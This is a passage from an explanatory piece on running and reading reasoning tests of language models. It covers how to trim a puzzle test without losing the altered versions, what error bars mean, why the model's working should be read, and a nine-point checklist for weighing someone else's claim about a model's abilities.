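The team can also drop the familiar versions, which saves a quarter of the runs. It can still count how many mistakes are familiar answers, but it can't measure how much success falls when the puzzle changes. Dropping the altered versions instead would be a serious error, because a model that just gives the familiar answers would score 100% and the team would conclude that it solves these puzzles perfectly.

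If nobody reads the model's working, the team can tell how often the model is right but not whether it reaches its answers by reasoning, because random slips and unsound working would look the same.

A smaller version of the test should cut puzzle types last. With 25 types instead of 50, the error bar for the all-or-nothing result would grow to ±18 points. Its lower end would be about 49% after allowing for the 5% of right answers with invalid working, so the test could no longer establish that the model "can" solve such puzzles.

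A team with little money could therefore keep all 50 types, use two altered versions of each and run each version twice. This takes 200 answers, a tenth of the original number. The team could also read the working behind one right answer per type, and would still have a good chance of telling the four results apart. This is a judgement about one invented test, since the International Network says that what teams with few resources should prioritise is still an open question.

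### A checklist for somebody else's claim

Published tests often omit details that a reader needs. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models and found that only 16% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 17% included questions chosen at random.

The first thing to settle is how much the person is claiming. A checklist in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) separates the claim that a model did something once from any claim that it would do so again, and puts statements about a model's abilities in the second group. One transcript is enough to support "it solved this puzzle", but "it can reason, but not consistently" needs answers to these questions:

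1. Which version of which model did they test, when, and with what prompt and settings?
2. Who chose the questions, and had they already seen how a model answered them?
3. What result would have proved the claim wrong, and did they say so before the test?
4. How many attempts did they make, including rerolls and abandoned prompts?
5. Did they run each question more than once, and on how many did the model give both right and wrong answers?
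6. Did they change familiar questions, and can people solve the changed ones?
7. Which wrong answers came up repeatedly, and did anybody check the working behind the right ones?
8. Which failures did they excuse, and did they apply the same checks to successes?
9. Does the error bar treat related questions and repeated runs as groups?
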